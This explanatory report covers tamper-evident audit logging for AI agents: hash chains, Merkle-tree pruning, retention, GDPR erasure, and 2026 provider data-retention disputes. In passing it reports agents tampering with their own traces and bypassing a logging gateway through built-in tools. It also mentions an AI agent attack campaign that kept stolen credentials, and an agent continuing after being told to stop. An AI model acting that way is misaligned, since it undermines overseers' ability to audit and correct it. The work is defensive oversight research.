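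An operator can also require an intent record, which the system writes before the agent acts. For example, the system records that the agent is about to send a refusal letter, then records the result in a later entry. If the system crashes in between, or somebody suppresses the result, an intent with no outcome remains. An investigator then knows that the agent tried to send the letter but may have to ask the recipient whether it succeeded. Kodathala's gateway similarly logs its verdict on a tool call before it tells the agent whether to go ahead.

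The gateway also keeps its log on a machine the agent has no credentials for. This matters because agents may tamper with their own traces, the subject of a 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues. But the log only covers actions that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in tools left on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

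The operator therefore has to disable the built-in tools and block other routes to the network. It can also keep passwords and access keys in the gateway, which Kodathala's design supports. If only the gateway holds the key to the lender's payment system, the agent can't make a payment there without leaving a record. This is stronger than telling the agent to log its actions, but it works only for actions that need a credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway on secure hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that outsiders don't have to trust the operator's account.

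The operator also has to decide what happens when the log fails. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw that blocks dangerous actions and records its decisions in a keyed hash chain with periodic checkpoints. The layer keeps enforcing its rules even if some audit records fail to arrive. This is sensible for a security layer, since an attacker could otherwise switch off the protection by breaking the log, but some decisions may go unrecorded. The lender could instead stop deciding loan applications until the log works again, because these decisions can usually wait an hour.

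### Logs under load

Ordinary software faults can lose entries too. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks each of an agent's actions and writes the verdict, the execution, a receipt and a closing record to an append-only file. When one process at a time wrote to the file, the log covered every action. When several wrote at once, they overwrote or garbled each other's records:

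| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Nobody had attacked the log, and the system gave no warning. Programs that read the file skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so anyone who looked only at the readable entries would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A hash chain computed afterwards from the surviving lines would have been valid.

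Jing fixed the fault by making each process lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five repetitions at each level, with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The loss rates come from one program on one Windows computer, so they are weak evidence about other systems. However, the fault is common and easy to overlook, because tests that run one action at a time never trigger it.

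The Agent Flight Recorder avoids the problem by sending all entries through a single writer, which also gives them a definite order. An operator can test for lost entries by having many agents perform a known number of actions at once and counting the entries. In the lender's case, comparing the log with the application system each day would also reveal lost entries.

A growing log can also slow down the agent, because the system searches it before some actions to check an approval or a signature. In Jing's measurements, searching a log of 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds for a recent record and 676 for the oldest. Reading the file backwards cut the time for recent records to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 because the program had to read everything after it. If search time grew in proportion to the log's length, finding the oldest of the lender's 1.8 million decisions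 this way, at one line each, would take about eight seconds unless the lender built an index or moved old entries to another file.

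## Can old entries be deleted or rotated out without breaking the proof?

Moving old entries to another file makes a log quicker to search and lets the operator delete the whole file when it expires. But hash chains and Merkle trees protect an entry by linking it to the rest of the log, so an operator who splits the log into files also has to preserve those links.

### A file that disappears

Suppose the lender closes its log every midnight and starts a fresh hash chain in a new file. On day 40 a fault makes the agent refuse every self-employed applicant, and an administrator deletes that day's file. Each of the other files still passes its own check, and nothing in them refers to the missing one.

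If the file names contain dates, a reader would notice the gap, though the lender could claim that the agent was switched off that day. If logrotate numbers the files, the administrator only has to rename the older ones to close the gap. He could also write a new file for day 40 with decisions that look better, because each file's chain is independent of the other files.

When a new chain starts each night, an outsider who received a checkpoint for every file could detect all of this, but only by keeping every checkpoint. With a single chain, the outsider can keep just the newest checkpoint, because it covers the whole log.

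### Linking each segment to the one before

The remedy is to start each new segment with the final hash of the previous one. The newest hash then depends on every segment since the log began. If day 40 is missing, day 41 starts with a hash that doesn't match the end of day 39, and the administrator can't fix the mismatch without changing every later day too.

*HMAC-chained audit log*, the operator's guide to Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents, describes such a log. Bernstein writes one file per day and gives each entry a keyed hash that covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash. The first entry of each day covers the hash of the last entry from the day before, so the chain continues from one file to the next.

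An operator can also seal the log by computing a Merkle root over all the daily files. If somebody deletes, inserts or reorders a file, the root no longer matches. The sealing command checks the chain first and by default does not seal a broken one, so nobody can hide a change by sealing the log again. However, Bernstein stores the seal in a folder next to the files, and anyone who can delete a file can probably delete the seal too, so the operator should keep a copy elsewhere.

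The link between segments breaks when the operator changes the secret key, which the guide recommends doing about once a year and after a leak or a change of staff. The operator archives the old chain and starts a new one from a row of 64 zeros, like the first. If the archive were deleted, the new chain would still pass every check. According to the guide, Bernstein has no way to change the key without this break. An operator could link the two chains by copying the old chain's seal into the first entry of the new one.

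Bernstein's archiver compresses files after 90 days but doesn't delete them, and a full check of the chain must include the compressed files. If the operator deletes the oldest files, the check has to start at the first remaining file, and the operator needs an outside record of that file's opening hash to show that the file is genuine.

The guide also offers a logrotate configuration with a limit of 90 rotations. Because logrotate counts rotations separately for each file name and Bernstein gives each day's file a new name, logrotate would rename each file once and never remove it. An operator who copied the configuration expecting a 90-day retention window would keep every entry.

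Segments can also contain Merkle trees. If the lender builds one tree a day and records each day's root in the first entry of the next day's tree, an applicant needs at most 14 hashes to show that her entry is in the tree for day 0. Connecting that tree to the one for day 200 takes 200 links of up to 14 hashes each, or about 90 KB. In one continuous tree, a consistency proof covering the same period would take less than 1 KB.

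### Pruning a tree of eight entries

An operator can delete old entries from a tree without cutting it into segments. If entries 1 to 4 of the earlier eight-entry tree have expired, the lender deletes them, along with the hashes A, B, C, D, AB and CD, and keeps only their joint hash, ABCD.

```
                   root
               /          \
          ABCD              EFGH
                           /    \
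                         EF      GH
                        /  \    /  \
                       E    F  G    H
                       |    |  |    |
                       5    6  7    8
```

The root stays the same, because the lender computes it from ABCD and EFGH and still has both. The inclusion proof for entry 6 still consists of E, GH and ABCD. The lender can also keep adding entries, because it needs only the joint hashes of the finished parts of the tree to do so.

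The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, gives a less tidy example in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates. An operator drops the first seven entries of a 13-entry log. It has to keep the joint hash of the first four, the joint hash of the next two, and the hash of the seventh, because the proof for the eighth entry uses all three.

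The groups of four, two and one are the powers of two that add up to seven. The same method gives the number of hashes for any cut. If the lender prunes a year of decisions, the 3.65 million entries split into 12 such groups, so it keeps 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. Any number of decisions close to that total would need at most 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes, in place of 730 GB.

### What the lender can no longer prove

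Suppose somebody has a copy of entry 3 and its inclusion proof, which consists of D, AB and EFGH. She can still compute the root from these and match it to the one the lender publishes, which shows that her copy is genuine even though the lender has deleted its own. But if she kept the entry without the proof, she can't prove that her copy is genuine, because the lender can no longer supply D or AB.

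Pruning can also prevent an auditor from linking an old checkpoint to the present log. Suppose she last visited when the log had three entries. To make the link, she needs the hashes AB, C and D, but the lender has only ABCD and can't recover them from it. She can't distinguish a lender that pruned honestly from one that changed entry 2 after her visit and then pruned the evidence.

A checkpoint taken at four entries would still link to the present log, but only because its root happened to be ABCD. The IETF draft doesn't require operators to support this case, only to provide consistency proofs between checkpoints that cover more entries than the operator has pruned.

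This affects auditors who visit rarely. If the lender prunes entries after 180 days and the regulator comes once a year, the regulator's last checkpoint will always fall in the pruned part. The regulator could visit at least every 180 days, or a witness could follow the log continuously and sign each new checkpoint. The lender could also send the regulator a consistency proof to a newer checkpoint before each pruning. This takes almost no effort, but someone has to remember to send it.

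The lender can avoid most of these problems by pruning less:

| What the lender keeps of a year's decisions | Space | Can it check a copy that turns up later? | Can it link an old checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 730 GB | Yes | Yes |
| The hash of every entry | 117 MB | Yes | Yes |
| Joint hashes only | At most about 700 bytes | Only if the holder kept a proof | Rarely, if the checkpoint falls in the pruned part |

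Storing 117 MB costs less than a cent a month, so the lender gains almost nothing by going from the second row to the third. It should normally delete the payloads and keep every entry's hash, from which it can recompute the rest of the tree. Pruning down to a few joint hashes makes more sense for public logs that serve billions of small entries to anyone who asks, or for an operator that must delete the individual hashes for privacy reasons.

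### Receipts that outlast the record

People affected by a decision can keep part of the evidence themselves. The IETF relies on a similar principle when someone finds a certificate that an authority should never have issued. A signed checkpoint covering the certificate's log entry and an inclusion proof are together enough to show that the authority certified the entry, even if nobody kept the certificate as the browser saw it.

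For the loan applicant, the equivalent is a signed checkpoint from day 0, her inclusion proof, and the record itself. With all three, she can prove on day 200 what the lender had logged about her, even if the lender has kept nothing. The checkpoint should also have witnesses' signatures. Once the lender has pruned the hashes linking this checkpoint to the current log, those signatures are her best evidence that the lender wasn't running a separate log for her.

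After a lender prunes a refused loan applicant's record, a receipt with only the record's hash is much less useful to her. It proves that the lender logged something, but not what income figure the agent had read. The lender could therefore log a short extract of each decision as a separate entry, giving the income, credit score and outcome, and print the same text on the refusal letter. She could then prove what income the lender had recorded, even if the lender kept no copy.

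Such a receipt has to remain usable after years in a drawer or on a phone. Kodathala tested how well QR code receipts survive handling. Each code contained identifiers, a hash of the message and a short authentication tag. He put the receipts through eight kinds of handling, such as compression, resizing, cropping and taking a screenshot, with 25 trials for each. On average, 94% of the codes could still be verified. A separate digital signature over the image file failed after any handling, because changing a single byte invalidates it.

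His tags use a secret key that the gateway shares with the user, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. A receipt therefore wouldn't convince a court that trusted neither side. A lender could put an ordinary public-key signature in the QR code instead. The signature (64 bytes) and the longest inclusion proof for a year's log (704 bytes) would both fit in the largest QR codes, which hold about 1,270 bytes at the strongest level of error correction. The printed code would be dense, though.

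Receipts can't replace an archive. People lose letters, and those who keep them tend to expect a dispute, so the surviving letters wouldn't give a regulator the fair sample of all applicants needed to compare refusals between neighbourhoods. Receipts are most useful to a single person with a specific complaint, who would otherwise have the most trouble proving anything.

### How public logs drop old entries

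Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, divides its logs into shards. Each shard accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually a year or half a year. Once all the certificates in a shard have expired, browsers no longer need it, and the operator can shut down the whole shard instead of removing entries from a running log.

Laurie and colleagues advise an operator who is closing a log to announce the closure, stop accepting certificates and publish a final checkpoint. The operator should keep the log running until every certificate in it has expired or appears in another log. After that, a researcher can examine an old certificate only if somebody has made a copy.

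The shards' trees aren't linked to one another. Browser makers publish lists of the logs they accept, so outsiders would notice if a current shard disappeared. The lender could get similar protection by registering each day's file with its regulator. But if it kept its own list of files, it could remove a file from the list.

Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, also splits its public log, Rekor. In Rekor's original design, the operators freeze one tree and open another, and each entry's identifier includes the number of its tree so that software can find it. They continue to serve the frozen trees because someone may install a package and check its signature years after its release. This rotation limits the size of each tree but not of the whole log, because the operators don't delete old entries.

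The IETF's certificate draft uses pruning instead. Each certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, runs its own log of everything it has certified. The authority sets a minimum index, the number of the oldest entry it still serves, and raises it as certificates expire. The resources needed to serve the log then depend on the retention window, not the log's age.

The IETF recommends that an authority prune an entry only after it and all earlier entries have been expired for a period such as six months. Website owners then have at least that long to notice a certificate they never requested. After pruning, anyone who starts monitoring the log sees only recent history. One certificate with a late expiry date delays the pruning of every entry after it.

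In slides on transparency.dev, the proposal's presenters argue that pruning makes sharding unnecessary. A pruned log keeps its identity, so a device that hasn't been updated for years can still recognise it, but the device would need an update to recognise each new shard. These details come from the July 2026 text and may change, since IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists a newer revision dated 1 November.

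Messaging services have a related problem with encryption keys. If a service secretly replaces a user's public key with its own, it can read messages meant for that user. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) proposes that services record everyone's keys in a log, which users' apps check regularly for keys they don't recognise. The draft, last revised on 2 November 2026, lets an operator set a maximum lifetime for log entries.

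That lifetime must be longer than the operator expects users to go between checks. If apps check once a week and entries last a year, a user normally has about 50 chances to notice a false key before its entry expires. But someone who doesn't open the app for 13 months could miss it.

McMillion and Linker also specify how to tell whether an entry has expired. The app subtracts the entry's timestamp from that of the newest entry and compares the result with the maximum lifetime. Both timestamps are in the log, so every user gets the same answer and the operator has no discretion over individual entries. If the app reaches an expired entry during a search, it skips to newer ones, so the operator can answer the search without the expired entry's contents.

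The lender could also calculate expiry from the dates in the log rather than let a clerk mark individual decisions as expired, since the clerk might choose embarrassing ones first.

### Labels that survive the entry

A rule based only on age is easy to check after pruning, because the surviving entries and checkpoints show roughly when the missing ones were written. Checking is harder when entries have different retention periods. Suppose the lender keeps ordinary decisions for 180 days but must keep any decision an employee overruled for five years. If it deletes everything after 180 days, the labels marking the overruled decisions are deleted too, and nobody can show that the lender broke the rule.

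The IETF acknowledges the same difficulty with certificates. Each entry contains its own expiry date, so once an authority has pruned the entry, outsiders may be unable to confirm that it had expired. They would need a copy from another source or a trusted summary of the dates.

Crosby and Wallach proposed a solution in 2009, which they called safe deletion. In their trees, each hash also covers a summary of the labels on all the entries beneath it. The lender could label each entry with the day until which it must be kept, and let each summary be the latest of those days:

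| Part of the tree | Keep until day |
|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 180 |
| Entry 2 | 180 |
| Entry 3, which an employee overruled | 1,825 |
| Entry 4 | 180 |
| AB | 180 |
| CD | 1,825 |
| ABCD | 1,825 |

On day 181 the lender may delete entries 1 and 2 and keep AB, whose summary shows that no entry beneath it still had to be kept. It may also delete entry 4 and keep D. If it also deletes entry 3 and provides only ABCD, the summary of 1,825 shows that an entry beneath it still had to be kept. The lender can't lower that number without changing the root.

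This method makes the lender prove that each deletion was allowed, but it relies on labels the lender itself assigned. If the lender wrongly labelled entry 3 as an ordinary decision on day 0, the tree will preserve that label. An auditor can discover the error only by reading the entry before it expires.

Crosby and Wallach also warn that auditors have to use old checkpoints before the operator deletes the entries around them. They point out that safe deletion saves no space on append-only storage. A lender that uses write-once disks has to set the write protection to expire when the retention window ends, or it won't be able to delete entries on time.

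### Expiry or destruction of evidence

A missing record may have expired on schedule, or somebody may have destroyed it because it was embarrassing. The remaining hashes look the same in both cases. To let others tell the difference, the lender has to log its deletion plans before it has a reason to misrepresent them.

The lender can begin by writing its retention rule into the log as an entry. For example, the rule could be to delete the content of a loan decision after 180 days unless there is a hold. The next checkpoint locks in the rule's wording and date. If the lender later changes the rule, it adds the change as a new entry, and the old version stays in the log.

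The rule should also say that a shorter window applies only to decisions made after the change. Otherwise the lender could receive a complaint on day 150, cut the window to 120 days and delete the record without breaking the rule.

The lender then records each deletion in a new entry. This entry lists which entries were deleted and when, the version of the rule applied, any entries spared because of a hold, and the hashes kept in place of the deleted entries. Kodathala's gateway similarly clears the encrypted content of rows that pass their retention period, marks the rows as redacted and appends the redaction to the hash chain. The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content itself. The outcome of every decision remains readable.

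At 1 KB a day, deletion records would add less than 400 KB a year to the lender's log. The lender can therefore keep them indefinitely, and it needs to, because without them nobody could explain the gaps in the log.

Announcing each deletion in advance would be better still. Suppose the lender logs on day 180 that it will delete the day-0 decisions in a week. Anyone who needs one of them has seven days to ask for a hold, and the wait takes 14 GB of extra storage. The announcement also serves as an intent record if the system crashes halfway through the deletion.

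An independent witness can compare these entries with the rule and with a list of holds:

| What the lender did | What a witness can conclude |
|---|---|
| Deleted the content on day 187, with no hold | It followed its rule |
| Deleted the content on day 150 and logged it | It broke its rule |
| Deleted the content on day 187 despite a hold | It broke the hold |
| Shortened the window on day 149 and deleted the content on day 150 | It broke its rule if the rule protects earlier decisions; otherwise the timing is suspicious |
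| Could not produce content that should still exist, and logged no deletion | It lost or destroyed the content, and the log can't show which |

Ordinary witnesses don't check deletions. The IETF draft cites two existing kinds of witness, one that only checks that a log is append-only and one that keeps a full copy of it. The draft allows other kinds but doesn't define one that checks deletions. A witness with a full copy would protect against destruction much better, but the lender would have to give it every applicant's financial information. A witness that checks deletions needs only entry numbers, dates, labels and hashes.

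The list of holds can't come from the lender alone, because a lender that wanted a record deleted could leave it off the list. The regulator or a court should be able to send a hold directly to the witness. If the applicant's letter includes her entry number, she can quote it in her complaint, and the witness learns that entry 41,308 is in dispute without learning whose it is.

Holding a single record past its deletion date is also easier with a Merkle tree than with daily files. The lender can delete the day's other 9,999 decisions and keep the disputed one, along with at most about 20 extra hashes that connect it to the root. The rest of the log can expire on schedule. The IETF's minimum index marks a single point before which an authority may drop everything, so a lender with holds also needs a list of exceptions.

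None of this proves that the lender deleted anything. A copy may survive in a backup, on an employee's laptop or with the company that stores its logs, and no cryptographic test can show that a copy doesn't exist. The lender can also delete records earlier than the log states. To catch that, an auditor could ask for a few random records during the last week of their retention period. A lender that routinely deleted early couldn't produce them.

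A witness also can't judge whether the rule itself is reasonable. The lender could adopt a 90-day window on the first day and follow it perfectly, knowing that most complaints about misread incomes arrive after four months, when the entries are already gone.

### Whether a pruned log is still append-only

One could object that a log with deleted content isn't append-only, even if its hashes still verify. McMillion and Linker require that an operator never remove an entry after showing it to a user, since it could otherwise remove evidence of its own misbehaviour. However, their protocol does allow entries to expire.

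The two rules are compatible if one applies to the commitments and the other to the content. In a pruned tree, the sequence of commitments is still append-only. The number of entries never falls, every new root extends the old one, and the lender can't put a different record where entry 3 used to be. The lender does remove 10,000 records from the content archive every night, so the archive isn't append-only, but if the lender keeps deletion records, they at least show that the removals happened.

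The objection is right about anyone who needs to read the log, because a valid hash can't replace the missing record. A company that advertises an append-only log should therefore state how long it keeps the content, because a customer could easily assume the content lasts as long as the log.

Pruning also lets a dishonest operator destroy the evidence of a fake entry. The lender could log a few random bytes in place of an embarrassing decision, wait 180 days and let them expire. All its proofs would remain valid, and the deletion would follow the rule. Random audits before the records expire would probably catch this if the lender did it often, but could easily miss a single fake.

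In that case, the applicant's receipt is more likely to expose the fraud. If the lender sends her the full record with its inclusion proof, her copy has to match the hash in the log, and random bytes won't. She can check this the day the letter arrives, when the lender must still be able to produce the original.

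## How do privacy rules and customers' demands limit what may be kept?

So far the lender has deleted old decisions to save money and to limit the damage from a theft. If its applicants live in the European Union, the law also requires it to delete those decisions eventually. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything in the lender's log.

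### What the GDPR requires

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, so the lender has to choose one and be ready to justify it. Keeping records for six months to answer complaints is fairly easy to justify, but keeping bank statements for ten years in case somebody has a question is much harder. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

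Article 17 adds a right to erasure. An applicant can ask the lender to delete her data, and the lender has to do so without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent she has since withdrawn. The lender normally has a month to respond.

Two exceptions matter most for audit logs. The lender may keep data that a law requires it to keep, such as logs still within the AI Act's minimum period, and data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Both exceptions apply only as far as necessary. The lender may keep the record of an applicant who has complained, but it may not keep every record forever just because one of its two million applicants might sue.

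If an applicant asks for erasure on day 50, the lender will therefore often refuse. By day 181 the lender has few grounds left to refuse, but it has already deleted the record on schedule. The right to erasure rarely conflicts with the log as a whole when the retention window is short. The conflict is much worse for a company that plans to keep its log permanently.

The refused loan applicant wants the lender to keep her data rather than erase it. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her require this when the lender no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. The lender must then store the data but may do little else with it. In effect, she can place a legal hold on her own data, but only if she asks before the record expires.

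### One item inside one entry

The right to erasure is hardest to apply when somebody objects to one item in a record that a lender otherwise still needs. Suppose an applicant realises on day 50 that a bank statement he uploaded shows his sister's payments to a clinic. The lender never needed those details to decide on a loan and has little reason to keep them, but it has good reasons to keep the rest of the record.

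Pruning whole segments of the log doesn't help, because the item is in the middle of a current entry. The lender probably breaks the law if it leaves the line in, but blacking it out changes the record's hash, and an auditor can't tell that change from tampering.

Corrections are easier. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the lender can't overwrite a misread income figure, because the log has to show what the agent read. It can instead append an entry that gives the correct figure and points to the old one, which is still accurate as a record of the misreading.

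The usual way to allow erasure is to store payloads outside the log and keep only their hashes in it. If the lender hashes each payload as a single piece, it can delete only the whole payload or none of it. It should split the record into fields, hash each field separately, and combine the field hashes into the hash of the entry. After the lender deletes the clinic payments, that field's hash remains, so an auditor can still check every other field. With 40 fields per decision and 48 bytes of extra data per field, this adds about 2 KB to a 200 KB record.

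### Guessing the data behind a hash

Someone who can't reverse a hash function can still look for the original value by hashing guesses and comparing the results. If the lender hashes an income in whole euros up to 200,000, there are only about 200,000 possible inputs. At a modest 10 million hashes a second, a laptop can try them all in a fiftieth of a second.

In 2014, after New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips, the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan recovered the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' medallion numbers. The city had replaced them with plain hashes, but the numbers follow a few short patterns, so he could hash every possible one and look up the originals.

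The lender has the same problem if it logs short extracts of its decisions, as the previous section suggested. An extract with an income, a credit score from 300 to 850 and one of two outcomes has about 220 million possible values, and the laptop can try them all in 22 seconds. In the eight-entry tree, the inclusion proof for entry 6 includes the hash of entry 5, so the applicant who receives that proof could work out the income, credit score and outcome in entry 5 without breaking into anything.

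The lender can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random value, before it hashes:

stored hash = H(salt ‖ field)

A 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried 10 billion hashes a second would need about 10²¹ years to test a single guess at the field with every salt. Cryptographers call the salted hash a commitment, because it hides the data but the lender can't later claim that it stood for something else.

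The salt has to be secret and different for every field, so the lender should store it with the payload and delete both together. Some systems use one secret value for the whole log. This is simpler, but the lender can't delete that value when a single entry expires, and a thief who obtains it can start guessing at every entry.

The applicant needs the salts to check her own record, so her receipt must include them. After day 180, she may be the only person who can show what the remaining hash stands for, but anyone else who copied the salt and the payload before deletion can also do so.

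### Destroying the key instead of the data

A company may not be able to delete a payload directly if it is on write-once disks or in dozens of backups. It can instead use crypto-shredding, which means encrypting each applicant's payload with a separate key before storing it, then destroying the key when the record expires. This makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once.

The lender then has to manage 3.65 million keys a year. At 32 bytes each they take up only 117 MB, but they need as much care as the data did. Without a backup of the keys, one disk fault could make the whole log unreadable. Backups, however, also preserve copies of destroyed keys. If the lender backs up the key table every night and keeps each backup for 35 days, a key destroyed on day 180 remains recoverable until about day 215, so the real retention window is about 215 days.

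A copy of the key may also survive in a server's memory, with an employee who exported it during a fault, or at another company that needed to read the data. A thief who has taken the encrypted payloads can keep them until a key turns up or the cipher becomes easier to break. The lender can remove some of this risk by deleting the payloads too, wherever that is still possible.

### Signatures and hashes that allow editing

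Other methods let somebody change a record without invalidating the signature or hash that protects it. One is the redactable signature, which cryptographers devised in the early 2000s. The signer hashes each field of a document with its own salt and signs the combined hashes. Anyone permitted to redact can then remove a field's text, but not replace it, and the signature still verifies because the field's hash stays in place.

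Removing only part of a record can still mislead. Suppose the agent refused an applicant because it read her income as €21,000 when she had entered €41,000. If the lender redacted only the figure she entered, the signed remainder would suggest that the agent had acted correctly. The lender should therefore log each redaction with its reason, and somebody other than the lender should approve it.

Chameleon hashes go further, because they let the holder of a secret number, the trapdoor, replace the content of an entry without changing its hash. A simple version computes the hash of a message *m* as

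CH(*m*, *r*) = *g*^(*m* + *x*·*r*)

where *x* is the trapdoor, *r* is a random number stored with the entry, and *g* is a public constant. The calculation in the exponent wraps round at a fixed number *q*, as hours do on a clock. People without the trapdoor compute the same hash from *g* and a public value *h* = *g*^*x*.

Two entries have the same hash if *m* + *x*·*r* leaves the same remainder when divided by *q*. Real systems use enormous numbers, but a small example has *q* = 11 and *x* = 3. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the sum is 11, which leaves a remainder of 0. To change the message to 7, the holder of the trapdoor picks *r* = 5. The sum is then 22, which also leaves 0, so the hash is the same and every later link in the chain stays valid.

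In this simple version, anyone who sees both versions of an edited entry can calculate the trapdoor by dividing the difference between the messages by the difference between the random numbers, and could then rewrite the whole log. When Ateniese, Magri and colleagues proposed chameleon hashes for blockchains in 2017, they used a stronger version that avoids this leak and showed how several parties could share the trapdoor.

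Even so, a chameleon hash defeats much of the purpose of a tamper-evident log, because a refused applicant would have to trust the holders of the trapdoor not to replace her record. If she kept the old version, she could show that two different records have the same hash, but not which came first. Sharing the trapdoor between the lender, its regulator and an auditor would make abuse less likely, but if those parties can meet to approve an edit, they could approve deleting a salted field instead. The ability to insert new content adds a lot of risk to an audit log, and the GDPR doesn't require it.

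### How aiAuthZ erases content

Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway uses the first of these approaches. When a record expires or someone requests its erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted payload but keeps the row, whose hash covers only a fingerprint of the content.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the gateway destroys no key. One master key encrypts all the sensitive columns, and the operator has to keep it to read the remaining records. Anyone with that key can therefore still read a database backup made before the erasure. The operator also has to let its backups expire, which would be unnecessary if each person's data had a separate key.

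The fingerprints are a second weak point. Kodathala describes the fingerprint of message content as a SHA-256 hash without a salt. This protects a long, unpredictable message, but someone could recover "approve the refund" or a nine-digit account number by hashing guesses until one matches. His claim that erased payloads become unrecoverable is therefore too strong for short ones.

Personal data may also remain in the fields that the gateway keeps. For each decision, the gateway records a reason, such as "path_denied" followed by the path of the file that the agent tried to open. If the file name contains a patient's name and diagnosis, both remain readable in the chain after the gateway erases the rest. An operator could prevent this by keeping only a code for the rule that blocked the call and moving the path to the erasable part.

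These faults look fairly easy to fix, and the basic design is sound.

### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

If the hash itself counts as personal data, deleting the payload isn't enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. It advises organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. Encrypting or hashing the data doesn't by itself exempt it from the law, and an organisation can't use the technical impossibility of deletion as an excuse. It must design the system so that deleting the data held elsewhere leaves nothing on the chain that anyone could reasonably link to a person.

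A salted hash can meet this test once the lender has deleted the payload and the salt. An unsalted hash of an income fails because anyone can hash possible incomes until one matches. France's regulator, the CNIL, similarly accepted in 2018 that deleting the secret behind a commitment comes close to erasure, but it left open whether the two are equivalent.

Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes need not be personal data for everyone who holds them. They remained personal data for the board, which could link the codes to people, but not necessarily for a recipient that couldn't. By this reasoning, a witness that sees only salted hashes probably holds no personal data, but the lender does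 as long as its application system links entry 41,308 to a name.

The lender therefore has to delete that link too, or at least give it its own retention period. Numbers and dates can also identify people. If the lender made only one decision at 3.12 on a Sunday morning, the time alone may identify the applicant to somebody who knows when they applied.

These methods all have the same cost for an investigator. The decision stays provable, but its grounds become unreadable.

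| Method | What an auditor can check after erasure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payload outside the log, salted hash inside | That the entry existed and when | The salt or payload may survive in a copy |
| Crypto-shredding | The same, and the unreadable payload may remain | The key may survive in a backup |
| Redactable signature | Every field that nobody removed | The redactor can remove context selectively |
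| Chameleon hash | Only that the current version fits the hash | Holders of the trapdoor can replace the content |

Splitting the record into fields limits how much is lost to an erasure request. The lender could delete the bank statement and address but keep the rule the agent applied and the type of document it relied on. An investigator could then see that the agent had refused somebody under the overtime rule, but not whether it had read the overtime pay correctly.

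### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days

Privacy law also affects what a model provider may keep, and in 2026 this became a commercial dispute. A deployer that promises its customers confidentiality has to make sure its provider keeps that promise too. Zero data retention is the simplest way to do that, but it means the provider can't review how people used its models.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its first Mythos-class models, and required all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, the company did not extend the rule to the latest version of its Opus model.

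Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks each request and then discards it may detect nothing wrong. Some attackers also use credentials stolen from legitimate business customers, and the theft shows only when an account's behaviour changes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. One AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

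Linking an account's requests can make an attack much easier to detect. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the attacker's requests is of a kind that attackers send twice as often as other people. One such request raises the odds that the account is hostile to only about 1 in 50,000. Twenty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by about a million, to roughly 10 to 1 in favour of an attack.

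The calculation also suggests an objection to Anthropic's argument: the provider could store a running score for each account and discard the text. But the provider can only score what it knew to look for when the request arrived. If it discovers a new method of attack in the third week, it needs the text from the first two weeks to find out who else has used it.

### Why customers objected

The customers' best argument against retention was that they had duties they couldn't delegate. A law firm has to protect privileged documents, a bank has to control who sees non-public information, and a drug company has similar duties over safety reports. According to Anthropic's account of its talks with customers, many also said that if a new company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. They generally accepted that retention was useful for security,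 but some still couldn't use a model that came with it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models. The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and it allows a provider to hold data for 30 days if there is a lawful reason and a suitable contract. Willing therefore overstates the objection when she writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. However, a provider that keeps data for its own safety purposes does more than follow its customer's instructions, and the customer has to explain this to the people the data is about.

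Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and a real risk to the business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

### OpenAI's alternative

In August, however, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention available to eligible business customers, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company agreed with Anthropic that some dangers become visible only over several interactions, and added the example of an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop.

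Under this system, the customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use this limited information to decide whether to take action against the account. The customer may choose to share the content to appeal or to help with an investigation.

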